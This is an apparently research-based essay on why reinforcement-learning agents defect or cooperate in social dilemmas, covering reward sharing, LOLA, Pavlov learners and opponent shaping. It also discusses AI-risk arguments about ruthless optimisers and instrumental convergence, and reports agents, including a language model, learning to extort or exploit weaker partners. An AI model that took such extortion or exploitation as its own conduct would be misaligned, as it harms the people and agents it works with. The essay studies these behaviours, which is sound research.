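He also assumes that nobody can read the agent's mind. If others can see an agent's motives, copying kind behaviour isn't enough, because they can choose partners who would cooperate even when they could gain by cheating. Omohundro's talk includes a similar exception, which he credits to Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by making itself value retribution and letting its opponent see this, because its threats then become credible. By the same reasoning, an agent could presumably also gain by making itself really care about a partner.

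Another commenter thought that character training, which tries to give a language model a stable and decent personality, would probably keep future systems from becoming ruthless. Byrnes expects this to fail if a system keeps learning for long enough, because the objective that guides its learning would gradually dilute what it had learned from humans.

Byrnes leaves open that a suitable objective could make a capable agent kind, but he thinks nobody knows how to write one that a powerful optimiser won't distort. For example, an AI system told that human happiness is good might forcibly drug people. Thorstad doubts that capable systems would interpret their goals so crudely. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave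 sensible moral reasons, which is decent evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan. But GPT-4o was only answering a question, and its training had not rewarded it for curing cancer by whatever means worked fastest.

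## The case that selfish rewards produce selfish policies

Omohundro and Byrnes both accept that a different objective would produce a different agent. Another reading of the grid experiments starts from that point and holds that agents use their capability to earn whatever the designers reward. An agent rewarded only for the apples it collects attacks when attacking brings it more apples, and a more capable agent finds better ways to attack. On this view, defection comes from the reward rule, and if designers change the rule, agents will use the same capability to cooperate.

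*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a February 2017 blog post from REINS, a research project at Utrecht University, is an early statement of this position. It argues that cooperation "all depends on the game" and warns against crediting the agents with compassion or morality, since for now we can conclude only that the system "optimises a function". But the post reverses the results of Leibo and colleagues, who found that more complex strategies led to less cooperation in Gathering and more in Wolfpack. It also calls the reason for the difference "fairly obvious", but an explanation that fits the reversed result so easily can't have predicted the real one.

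The position has its philosophical basis in the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, intelligence alone would not make an agent more selfish or kinder. Bostrom adds that if designers manage to give an agent a stable goal, a more intelligent agent will pursue it more resourcefully.

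The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal that respects humans. He also defends instrumental convergence in the same paper. So one can consistently believe that ruthlessness comes from the objective and that most objectives we know how to write would produce it.

Recent papers on multi-agent learning often start from a similar position. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) says that standard reinforcement learning on individual rewards can encourage self-interested behaviour and degrade shared resources. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that newer algorithms still optimise each agent's own return, even when they use information about the whole group during training. It also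 cites the agents' simultaneous learning as a cause, so it doesn't attribute the problem to the reward alone.

### One number in Pong

Two years before the Gathering experiments, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues tested what happens when only the reward changes (*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). They used Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles to hit a ball past each other. Each player learned independently, using its own deep Q-network of the same design. A player always lost 1 point for missing the ball, but they varied the reward for getting it past the opponent, $\rho$, from +1 to −1.

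| Reward for scoring ($\rho$) | Hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 393 |

At +1 the agents tried to beat each other. At −1, where both lost a point whenever either one missed, they kept the ball in play. Some pairs moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball back and forth in a straight line, which could go on indefinitely. Other rallies ended much sooner, so rally lengths varied very widely around the averages in the last two rows.

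The agents' behavior closely followed their rewards. When $\rho$ was zero or below, no agent could earn a positive reward, so the safest option was not to play. The agents stopped serving, and the game usually restarted only when a random action launched the ball.

Competitive Pong is zero-sum, though, so one player's gain always equals the other's loss. No outcome is better for both players than another, so it isn't a social dilemma and trying to win isn't defection. The settings between 0 and +1 come closer to a social dilemma. At +0.5, two equally good players each lose a quarter of a point on average whenever the ball goes out. Both would do better with an endless rally, but each still gains by scoring, and the agents there kept playing to win.

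The results for negative scoring rewards fit the position less well. At −0.5, the scorer loses half a point and both players would do best to keep the ball in play, yet rallies lasted only about six hits. The agents learned to cooperate only when the reward was well below the level at which it stopped favouring attack. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that their learning rule, which tends to overestimate future rewards, may have delayed the shift to cooperation.

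### Adding other agents' results to the reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward in games that are social dilemmas. They borrowed a formula from behavioural economics that subtracts a penalty for unequal results:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward. $B_i$ is the average amount by which the other agents are ahead of it, counting zero for any that aren't, and $A_i$ is the average amount by which it is ahead of them, counted the same way. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much the agent loses by being behind the others, and $\beta_i$ how much it loses by being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe these two penalties as simplified models of envy and guilt. Because agents on a grid collect rewards at different times, the researchers applied the formula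 to running totals in which rewards count for less and less as they get older.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator yields 4 points and a lead of 4, so it is worth $4 - 4\beta$. Once $\beta$ exceeds 1/4, this is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation, which removes the incentive to defect out of greed. But cooperating with a defector is now worth $-4\alpha$ instead of 0, which strengthens the incentive to defect out of fear that the other player will defect.

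Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on two games. Harvest is a version of Perolat and colleagues' apple game, in which overharvesting destroys the supply. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Agents with purely individual rewards did badly in both. Penalizing agents for getting more reward than others helped most in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Penalizing them for getting less helped most in Harvest. Agents in that game could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50, and a single agent with this penalty was enough to stop the others from overharvesting, though the group lost many points to the fines.

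When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. The agents were still losing points for inequality, so the penalties must have worked partly by arriving soon after the behaviour that caused them. This complicates all experiments that change agents' rewards, because a new reward can change how easy a policy is to learn as well as whether it earns more reward than the alternatives.

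Their agents could also see everyone's running totals, which real agents often couldn't. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents can see what others do but not what rewards they get, so each agent estimates those rewards from its own. The estimates provide the same benefits as knowing the true rewards in some settings but not in others.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, ran a simpler test in which only the weight on guilt changed. Two agents took turns choosing between a safe payoff and a gamble, and each choice affected both of them. If a gamble went badly for the partner, the agent that chose it lost points in proportion to the partner's shortfall. Agents chose the safe option 10% of the time with no guilt term, 40% with a weight of 1, and 46% with a weight of 1.118, which Mehta and Shah estimated from human data. Humans chose it 48% of the time.

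The close match to humans deserves little weight, because the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and each setting had only one training run. The agents without guilt also had the highest combined return, so the safer choices here aren't evidence that agents were serving the group. Still, changing one term of the reward greatly changed the agents' behaviour in this test.

### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

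None of this tells us how much an agent's reward has to change before cooperation pays. Reward exchange gives a number. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) have each of $n$ players keep a share $s$ of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Player $i$ then receives

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives individual reward, and setting $s = 1/n$ gives team reward, in which every player receives the average of all the rewards.

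In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the row player's payoffs after the exchange are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 4(1 − s) |
| **Defect** | 4s | 1 |

If both players do the same thing, each gives away as much as it receives. A lone defector keeps $4s$ of its 4 points and receives nothing, because the cooperator has nothing to share. The cooperator receives the other $4(1-s)$.

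Cooperating is better against a cooperator when $3 > 4s$ and against a defector when $4(1-s) > 1$. Both conditions simplify to $s < 3/4$. For example, if each player keeps 60% of its reward, cooperating yields 3 points instead of 2.4 against a cooperator, and 1.6 instead of 1 against a defector.

The two conditions agree because the defector always gains 1 point from defecting and the other player always loses 3. After the exchange, the defector keeps $s$ of the gain and bears $1-s$ of the loss, so defecting lowers the defector's total when $3(1-s)$ is greater than $s$.

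A game's self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while still doing better by cooperating. It is 3/4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2/3 in both Chicken and Stag Hunt. Players therefore need to share less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other two games, even though it is the only one in which defecting is always the better choice.

Larger groups need more sharing because each player receives a smaller part of what any other player earns, so its reward reflects less of the harm it does. If a defector still gains 1 point and costs the others 3 in total, spread evenly among them, the self-interest level for $n$ players is $3/(n+2)$, which is 3/5 for three players and 1/3 for seven.

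### Seven agents on a grid

In a grid game, the self-interest level has to come from experiments, because nobody can list every policy and calculate its payoff. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents at different values of $s$. They used Commons Harvest, where a patch of apples never grows back once agents have picked them all, and Clean Up, a version of the river game, with seven agents in each.

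The agents learned independently with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Their networks had a memory component, which the 2017 Gathering agents lacked.

Willis and colleagues first trained the agents on individual reward, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven ate everything and ended up with very little. Although the scoring rule was the same throughout, an agent that takes the last apple bears the whole future loss if it is alone and only a fraction of it in a group of seven. Individual reward is therefore harmful only to the extent that other agents bear the losses.

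The next step was to lower $s$ gradually, starting from these selfish policies. This is a demanding test because the agents have to unlearn selfish play. The table shows the group's average total reward at values of $s$ around the point where behaviour changed.

| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
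| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents could keep without making the total reward statistically worse than the best. The estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up.

These numbers look low largely because of the size of the group. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward gets about 0.12 of each other agent's, so another agent's apple is worth about 40% as much to it as its own. At 0.25, it is worth half as much. The seven-player prisoner's dilemma above has a level of 1/3, so the temptation to defect in these games isn't unusually strong.

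In Clean Up, the exchange also changed how the agents divided the work. Before it, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time, collecting no apples and earning its reward entirely from its share of the others' harvest.

The estimates are rough. They come from five training runs per game, and the Clean Up estimate depends on the statistical cutoff. Willis and colleagues used 0.1, and the p-value at $s = 0.29$ was 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would have been the same as for Commons Harvest.

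Agents at lower values of $s$ had also trained for longer, so extra practice could explain some of the improvement. A second experiment helps address this by training each group at one fixed value of $s$. Willis and colleagues formed the groups from agents that had only ever played alone. Groups trained with individual reward never learned to cooperate. In both games, groups trained at the estimated self-interest level did best, outperforming those trained with full team reward. Groups with a slightly higher $s$ also learned to cooperate, but took longer.

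The algorithm and starting policies were the same and only the scoring differed, so this is strong evidence that individual scoring caused the overharvesting in Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues also mixed trained cooperators and defectors, and confirmed that an individual got more reward by defecting, however many of the others cooperated.

### When selfish agents miss a selfish gain

The third game in the same study, Externality Mushrooms, turned out differently. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours:

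- a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it
- a green one gives 2 points, shared equally among all five agents
- a blue one gives 3 points, shared among everyone except the eater
- an orange one destroys red mushrooms.

A selfish agent can benefit from eating green mushrooms, even though a green one gives it only 0.4 points and a red one gives it 1. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so the agent earns points again when others eat the new green ones. Willis and colleagues found that agents were generally better off with the more cooperative policies, even if they cared only about their own rewards.

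Agents that trained in the full group from the start didn't discover this. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned less reward as a result. The benefit of eating a green mushroom arrived many steps later, when another agent ate one, and PPO failed to link that benefit to the earlier action. Agents did learn to eat green mushrooms when they began alone and the others joined gradually. A green mushroom is worth 2 points to a lone agent, so eating one was rewarded immediately, and agents kept doing so as the group grew.

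Reward exchange slightly worsened the results of these better-trained agents. By Willis and colleagues' definition, the game isn't a social dilemma, partly because the group does best when one agent defects.

The agents that ate red mushrooms looked selfish, but they were bad at serving their own interests. A more capable selfish learner would have cooperated more. This is evidence against attributing defection directly to the scoring rule, and against the view that capability makes selfish agents less cooperative.

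### How much sharing is too much

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, compared individual and shared reward across nine games. They describe each level of sharing by a ratio: how much a point for another agent is worth compared with a point of one's own. The ratio is 0 for individual reward and 1 for common reward, their term for team reward. These are the average returns in five of the games:

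| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Individual reward gave the worst result in all nine games. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. Too few of the selfish agents did, so they collected nothing, and none of them profited at another's expense.

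However, common reward was best in only five of the nine. In Clean Up, sharing at a ratio of 0.5 produced almost twice as much as common reward. This supports Du and colleagues' objection that team reward makes it hard to tell which agent earned what. When seven agents share a common reward, on average six-sevenths of each agent's reward comes from points the others scored.

Hughes and colleagues give further reasons for avoiding team reward. The problem of agents receiving rewards they did nothing to earn gets worse as groups grow, and an agent may not be able to find out what rewards the others received, for example because of privacy. They also argue that agents trained on team reward overfit to the partners they trained with.

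Partial sharing is a reasonable response to this objection, but no single amount works everywhere. In Gift Refinement, an agent can keep a token, worth 1 point, or give it to another agent, which triples it. An agent should therefore benefit from giving if it values another agent's point at more than a third of its own. Yet at a ratio of 0.5 the agents earned only 299, compared with 505 under common reward. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a strong incentive to free-ride. Alternatively, giving may be hard to learn when the benefit is modest and arrives only after the other agent uses the token.

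The amount of reward sharing needed also varies between versions of the same game. In Willis and colleagues' version of Commons Harvest, a ratio of about 0.4 was enough. In Guo and colleagues' open version, which had a different layout and training set-up, agents needed common reward to get within 5% of the best result.

Rewards can also be too altruistic. Guo and colleagues tried a scheme that rewards agents for approaching a chosen balance between their own and others' rewards. At its most altruistic setting, agents in Harvest: Open left more apples on the map than agents with common reward and earned less, about 255 compared with 420. Guo and colleagues explain that agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them. The agents were again doing what their reward favoured, which here was bad for the group.

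### Whether the claim is a tautology

A sceptic could say that selfish rewards produce selfish policies by definition, because reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to collect more reward. And if defenders of the position can explain both defection and cooperation by saying that the behaviour brought more reward, no result could count against them. The REINS post, which has its two results swapped, shows that this is a real risk.

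One testable version of the claim is that if we take agents of the same design and change only whose results count towards their reward, their behaviour will change at roughly the point where the incentives change. For a matrix game, we can calculate that point in advance. If the agents in Commons Harvest had continued to strip the patches regardless of what share of their own rewards they kept, this version would have been false and we would have had to look for another cause.

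The claim that reward explains an agent's behavior is sometimes false, or at least incomplete. The Pong agents kept losing the ball after scoring had stopped earning reward. The mushroom eaters missed a policy that would have earned them more. In Clean Up, common reward gave agents every incentive to serve the group, but they did better with half-shared reward. The scoring rule determines which policies earn reward, but which of those an agent finds depends on its ability to learn.

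For the same reason, an improvement under shared reward doesn't prove that selfish incentives caused the earlier failure. In Guo and colleagues' version of the mushroom game, sharing at a ratio of 0.5 raised returns from 232 to 415. Part of that gain may come from the changed incentives. But sharing also raises the immediate reward for eating a green mushroom, so agents no longer have to discover a distant benefit. A better learner might also have earned higher returns with individual rewards.

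The evidence on capability also has a gap. Tampuu, Willis, Guo and their colleagues changed the reward and kept the networks essentially the same. They showed that the reward can change behaviour at a given level of capability, which supports the first half of the position. Testing the second half, that extra capability will serve a shared reward as readily as a selfish one, would require training small and large networks under both kinds of reward in the same game. Researchers have since trained a language model on summed rewards, but they also mainly changed the reward.

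### Who would agree to share

Even if the scoring rule is to blame, someone still has to notice the problem and be able to fix it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) observes that individual rewards often interact to create social dilemmas that designers didn't expect, and that designing a reward is hard even for a single agent. Gathering's designers knew they were building a conflict over apples, but a company that scores each agent on that agent's own sales might create a similar conflict without realising it.

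A designer who controls every agent can change the rewards, but this is harder when the agents have different owners. In their earlier paper, Willis and colleagues criticise schemes that add a reward for helping others, because it is often unclear where the extra reward would come from or why a self-interested agent would accept it. They prefer reward exchange because it only redistributes points the game already awards, and the players can agree to it in a contract before they start.

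In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players should both want that contract, since it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. In Chicken, a player that expects the other to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign, because it can get 4 points by defecting and only 3 under the contract. Some selfishly scored agents cooperate without a contract, depending on how they learn and whom they play against.

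## The case that learning method and co-players decide

An agent rewarded only for its own points can still do best by cooperating if others will retaliate when it defects. Individual reward therefore doesn't imply defection. When agents with individual rewards do defect, training is a third possible cause, besides reward and intelligence. Their learning method may never have led them to the cooperative solution, or their training partners may have given them no reason to find it. In Externality Mushrooms, for example, selfish agents learned to eat the green mushrooms only if they began alone.

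### How patient an agent must be

Suppose two players meet again and again without knowing which round is the last. Each follows a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: it cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. A player who never defects gets R in every round, which is worth $R/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

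$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \ge T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

In the standard prisoner's dilemma this threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3, the same as against tit for tat. With a discount factor of 0.2, defecting is worth 4.25 points and cooperating 3.75, so a selfish player should defect.

The threat to retaliate forever is also credible. As Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium too, so a player who has begun to retaliate gains nothing by being the only one to stop.

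Many of the experiments use discount factors above 0.9, well over the threshold of one third. If self-interest and patience were enough for cooperation, selfish agents would usually cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But the threshold assumes that agents can remember a defection and respond to it. The Gathering agents couldn't, which may be why patience made them attack more.

### Why independent learners miss the cooperative solution

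Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of independent learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 0 and the other player got −3. With these payoffs, cooperation can be sustained if the discount factor is at least 1/2, and here it was 0.96. The agents knew what both players had done in the previous round, so they could have learned tit for tat, but they learned to defect after every outcome.

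The agents probably defect because of how they start. A newly initialised agent's moves have no systematic relation to what its partner did last round. Against such a partner, defecting gains a point per round and provokes no retaliation, so both agents learn to defect. Once they have, an agent that cooperates alone loses a point per round, and neither agent has ever met a partner that rewarded cooperation. Noisy data can't explain the defection, because in one version of the experiment the agents calculated exactly how each small change in their policy would affect their return.

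Independent learning also ignores how each agent's defections teach the other to defect.

### LOLA, step by step

Foerster and colleagues designed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, to take that effect into account. They describe it as the first multi-agent method that aims to shape what other agents learn.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, here the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the agents' expected discounted returns. An independent learner changes $\theta_1$ in whatever direction most increases $V_1$, treating $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent does the following:

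1. It predicts the other agent's next learning step, assuming that the other is an independent learner with step size $\eta$. The predicted step is $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. It depends on $\theta_1$, because the first agent's policy affects which changes are profitable for the second.
2. It estimates what its own return will be after that step, $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, which is roughly $V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$.
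3. It changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that most increases this estimate, including the effect of $\theta_1$ on the predicted step.

With step size $\delta$, the resulting update is

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The first term alone is independent learning. The second combines how much the first agent would gain from a change in the other's policy with how far it can steer that change. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains when its partner cooperates more, and it can steer the partner that way by cooperating mainly after the partner has cooperated. The second term therefore favours reciprocity, even though the agent tries to increase only its own return.

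Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents played tit for tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while independent learners averaged −1.98, close to full defection. When the agents had to estimate the effects of policy changes from sampled games, LOLA was less reliable but still reached −1.17.

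Foerster and colleagues also used a grid game in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) says LOLA showed that self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes "with the appropriate learning rule". LOLA agents and independent learners had the same rewards, so reward design can't explain the difference between them. Intelligence might, because a LOLA agent has more foresight than an independent learner, and in most of these experiments it could read its partner's parameters directly. When it had to infer them from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins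 fell to about 60%. These results are therefore consistent with the view that the independent learners defected because they weren't intelligent enough. Separating learning method from ability requires experiments in which equally capable agents learn to behave differently.

### Q-learners that leave mutual defection

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that agents which begin by always defecting can learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, even though no agent models its partner's learning. The agents use Q-learning, the same kind of rule as the Gathering agents, but remember both players' last moves.

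Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Two Pavlov players cooperate indefinitely. If one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, so the punishment lasts only one round. Because the punishment is so short, sustaining cooperation requires more patience under Pavlov than under grim trigger. The discount factor must exceed $(T-R)/(R-P)$, which is 1/2 in the standard matrix.

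The proof depends on the estimates the agents start with. In the main experiments, mutual cooperation gave each player 3.6 points, mutual defection 2, and a lone defection 3.8 for the defector and 1.8 for its victim. The discount factor was 0.6, so defecting together forever is worth 5 points and cooperating together forever is worth 9. Learning then goes through these stages:

- **From constant defection to alternation.** Each mutual defection moves the estimate for defecting again towards its true value of 5. The agents haven't tried cooperating after mutual defection, so that estimate stays where it started. If it started above 5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both agents cooperate.
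- **From alternation to Pavlov.** The agents still defect after mutual cooperation, so they switch back and forth. The estimate for defecting at that point moves towards 6.5, the value of alternating forever. If the untried estimate for continuing to cooperate started between 6.5 and 9, it eventually becomes the higher one, and the agents stop defecting.

The same agents, with the same rewards and learning rule, don't reach Pavlov if their initial estimates fall outside the required ranges. Since only the initial estimates differ, neither rewards nor ability can explain defection in that case.

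The theorem guarantees that the agents reach Pavlov if they make no random moves. If they make random moves at a small rate and learn in small steps, they are guaranteed to reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy with high probability. When agents made 20% of their moves against their own estimates, none of the experimental runs produced cooperation. The temptation to defect was also mild in these experiments, since a defector gained 0.2 points in one round and lost 1.6 in the next.

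The most serious limitation is self-play, in which both players use the same table of estimates. After a mutual defection, they make the same move unless one of them moves at random. The first agent to try cooperating is almost never exploited, because its partner tries cooperating in the same round, a protection that separate learners lack. Bertrand and colleagues say that their proof currently depends on self-play, but cite simulations in which separate learners changed strategies repeatedly and still mostly played Pavlov. They also trained a neural network version, again in self-play, and it went from constant defection to Pavlov.

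### Extortion

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) investigates why learning-aware agents cooperate. Its learning-aware agent plays many games in a row against a partner that updates its policy between games. The agent maximises only its own total reward across all the games, including those played after the partner has learned from earlier ones. It doesn't need access to the partner's parameters.

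Against an independent learner, such an agent learns extortion rather than fair cooperation. It plays so that its partner does best by cooperating, while it takes most of the benefit itself.

For example, in the standard prisoner's dilemma, suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects and cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates. If the partner always defects, both average 1 point per round. If the partner always cooperates, the partner averages 1.8 points and the extorter 3.4. A patient partner should therefore cooperate, though the extorter gets three quarters of their combined gain over mutual defection. If the extorter always cooperated after its partner did, each would get 3 points.

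Extortion leads to cooperation when two extorters learn against each other, because each one's policy makes cooperating more rewarding for the other. Meulemans and colleagues first trained agents to extort independent learners, then trained two of them against each other, and their extortion policies became cooperative.

However, groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection if they started there. All the agents updated their policies at the same slow rate, so none saw another learn during the games it was trying to do well in. Groups that also included independent learners did learn to cooperate. Playing against independent learners taught the learning-aware agents that they could influence a partner, and playing against each other pushed them from extortion to cooperation.

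In the same analysis, LOLA agents that looked a few steps ahead in their partner's learning cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead did badly against each other. Each was trying to extort the other, and neither gave way. A new independent learner that played against one of them ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so their policies weren't simply to defect. Looking further ahead made these agents less cooperative, even though their rewards hadn't changed.

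### Training against a mixed pool

Meulemans and colleagues had to decide in advance which agents would learn quickly and which slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this division and instead changed whom the agents trained with.

The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. Each agent was a small recurrent network that could use the game's full history so far. It was trained only on its own reward and treated its opponent as part of the environment.

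An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round, and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it had.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. The other, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the rest of the game and favours moves that lead to higher rewards in simulated continuations. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

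They then made two changes, separately:

| Training condition | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Half learning agents, half random fixed strategies | Cooperation |
| Learning agents only | Defection |
| Mixed pool, but agents know who the opponent is | Defection |

In the last condition, agents received a fixed opponent's exact probabilities, or a signal that the opponent was another learner. This information eliminated cooperation. An agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to work out how the opponent plays and adjust during the game. It can also use a separate policy against other learners, and that policy probably develops much as it would under ordinary independent learning.

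#### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation by training agents one stage at a time.

The agents first trained only against random fixed strategies. They learned to identify an opponent's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply. The network's parameters don't change during the game, so the agent adapts only by using what it has seen so far, which is called in-context learning.

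They then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. Because the frozen agent still adjusted to its co-player, the new agent could lead it into cooperating on unfair terms. The new agent averaged about 0.9 points per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, the latter exceeding the 1 point available from mutual cooperation. The A2C agent's exploitation was irregular and looked more like a complicated trick than a steady extortion policy.

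**Mutual cooperation.** Finally, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each agent's extortion made the other cooperate more within the game, and training then reinforced that cooperation. PPI agents came to cooperate. A2C agents did too at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

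In the full experiment, these effects occur together. Playing against the fixed strategies keeps the agents adaptive, which exposes them to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion pushes them towards cooperation. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other early in a game and then cooperated more as it went on.

This is the best evidence for the third explanation. The scoring rule, the payoffs and the size of the networks were the same in every condition, so neither selfish reward nor capability can account for the difference. Removing the fixed strategies also changed the games on which PPI's network was first trained, which could have affected its result, but A2C had no such preliminary training and gave the same result.

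It is less clear how general the finding is. Weis and colleagues tested only a two-player game with two possible moves, and they tuned A2C's settings separately for each experiment. The game also ended after 100 rounds, so players who could reason backwards from the last round should defect throughout. The researchers expect small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but larger networks might not.

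### Whether this cooperation is cold

Cooperation that comes from mutual extortion doesn't show that the agents give any weight to each other's results. They were scored only on their own points, and they cooperated because their partners could punish defection. By the usual definition, their strategy is as selfish as a defector's. The difference between this and cooperation out of concern for the partner appears when the partner can't retaliate effectively.

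Agents that take account of a co-player's strategy or learning usually exploit a co-player that does not do the same. The agents of Weis and colleagues defected at a high rate once they identified an opponent as a fixed strategy unlike tit for tat. A LOLA agent playing against an independent learner got −1.28 per round, while its partner got −1.54. In a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues got independent learners to do more of the cleaning.

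Some of the exploited partners still benefited. An independent learner scored higher against LOLA (−1.54) than against another independent learner (−1.99), and the partners in the cleaning game earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. But exploitation can also leave the partner worse off. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both learned independently, they ended in mutual defection with 1 point each per round. When one copy instead learned across several of its partner's updates, it got 3.96 points per round and its partner got 0.10, although the partner would have got at least 1 by always defecting.

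In Stag Hunt, the same method led both players to cooperate and earn about 3.96 each, because cooperation was also best for the model doing the shaping. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues got cooperation only by changing that model's payoffs so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. So the learning method made the model better at influencing its partner, and the model's payoffs determined how it used that influence.

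This is compatible with the claim that learning method and co-players can decide whether selfish agents defect, since that claim is about behaviour, but it makes the claim less reassuring. Selfish agents that cooperate with their equals may treat weaker partners very differently, and a test that pairs them only with copies of themselves would miss this.

### When cooperation harms someone else

Whether cooperation is good also depends on whom the game leaves out. Suppose two shops sell the same product. If both charge a high price, each makes a good profit. Either could make more by undercutting the other, but if both cut their prices, both make less. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shops cooperate by keeping prices high, and customers, who aren't players in the game, pay more as a result.

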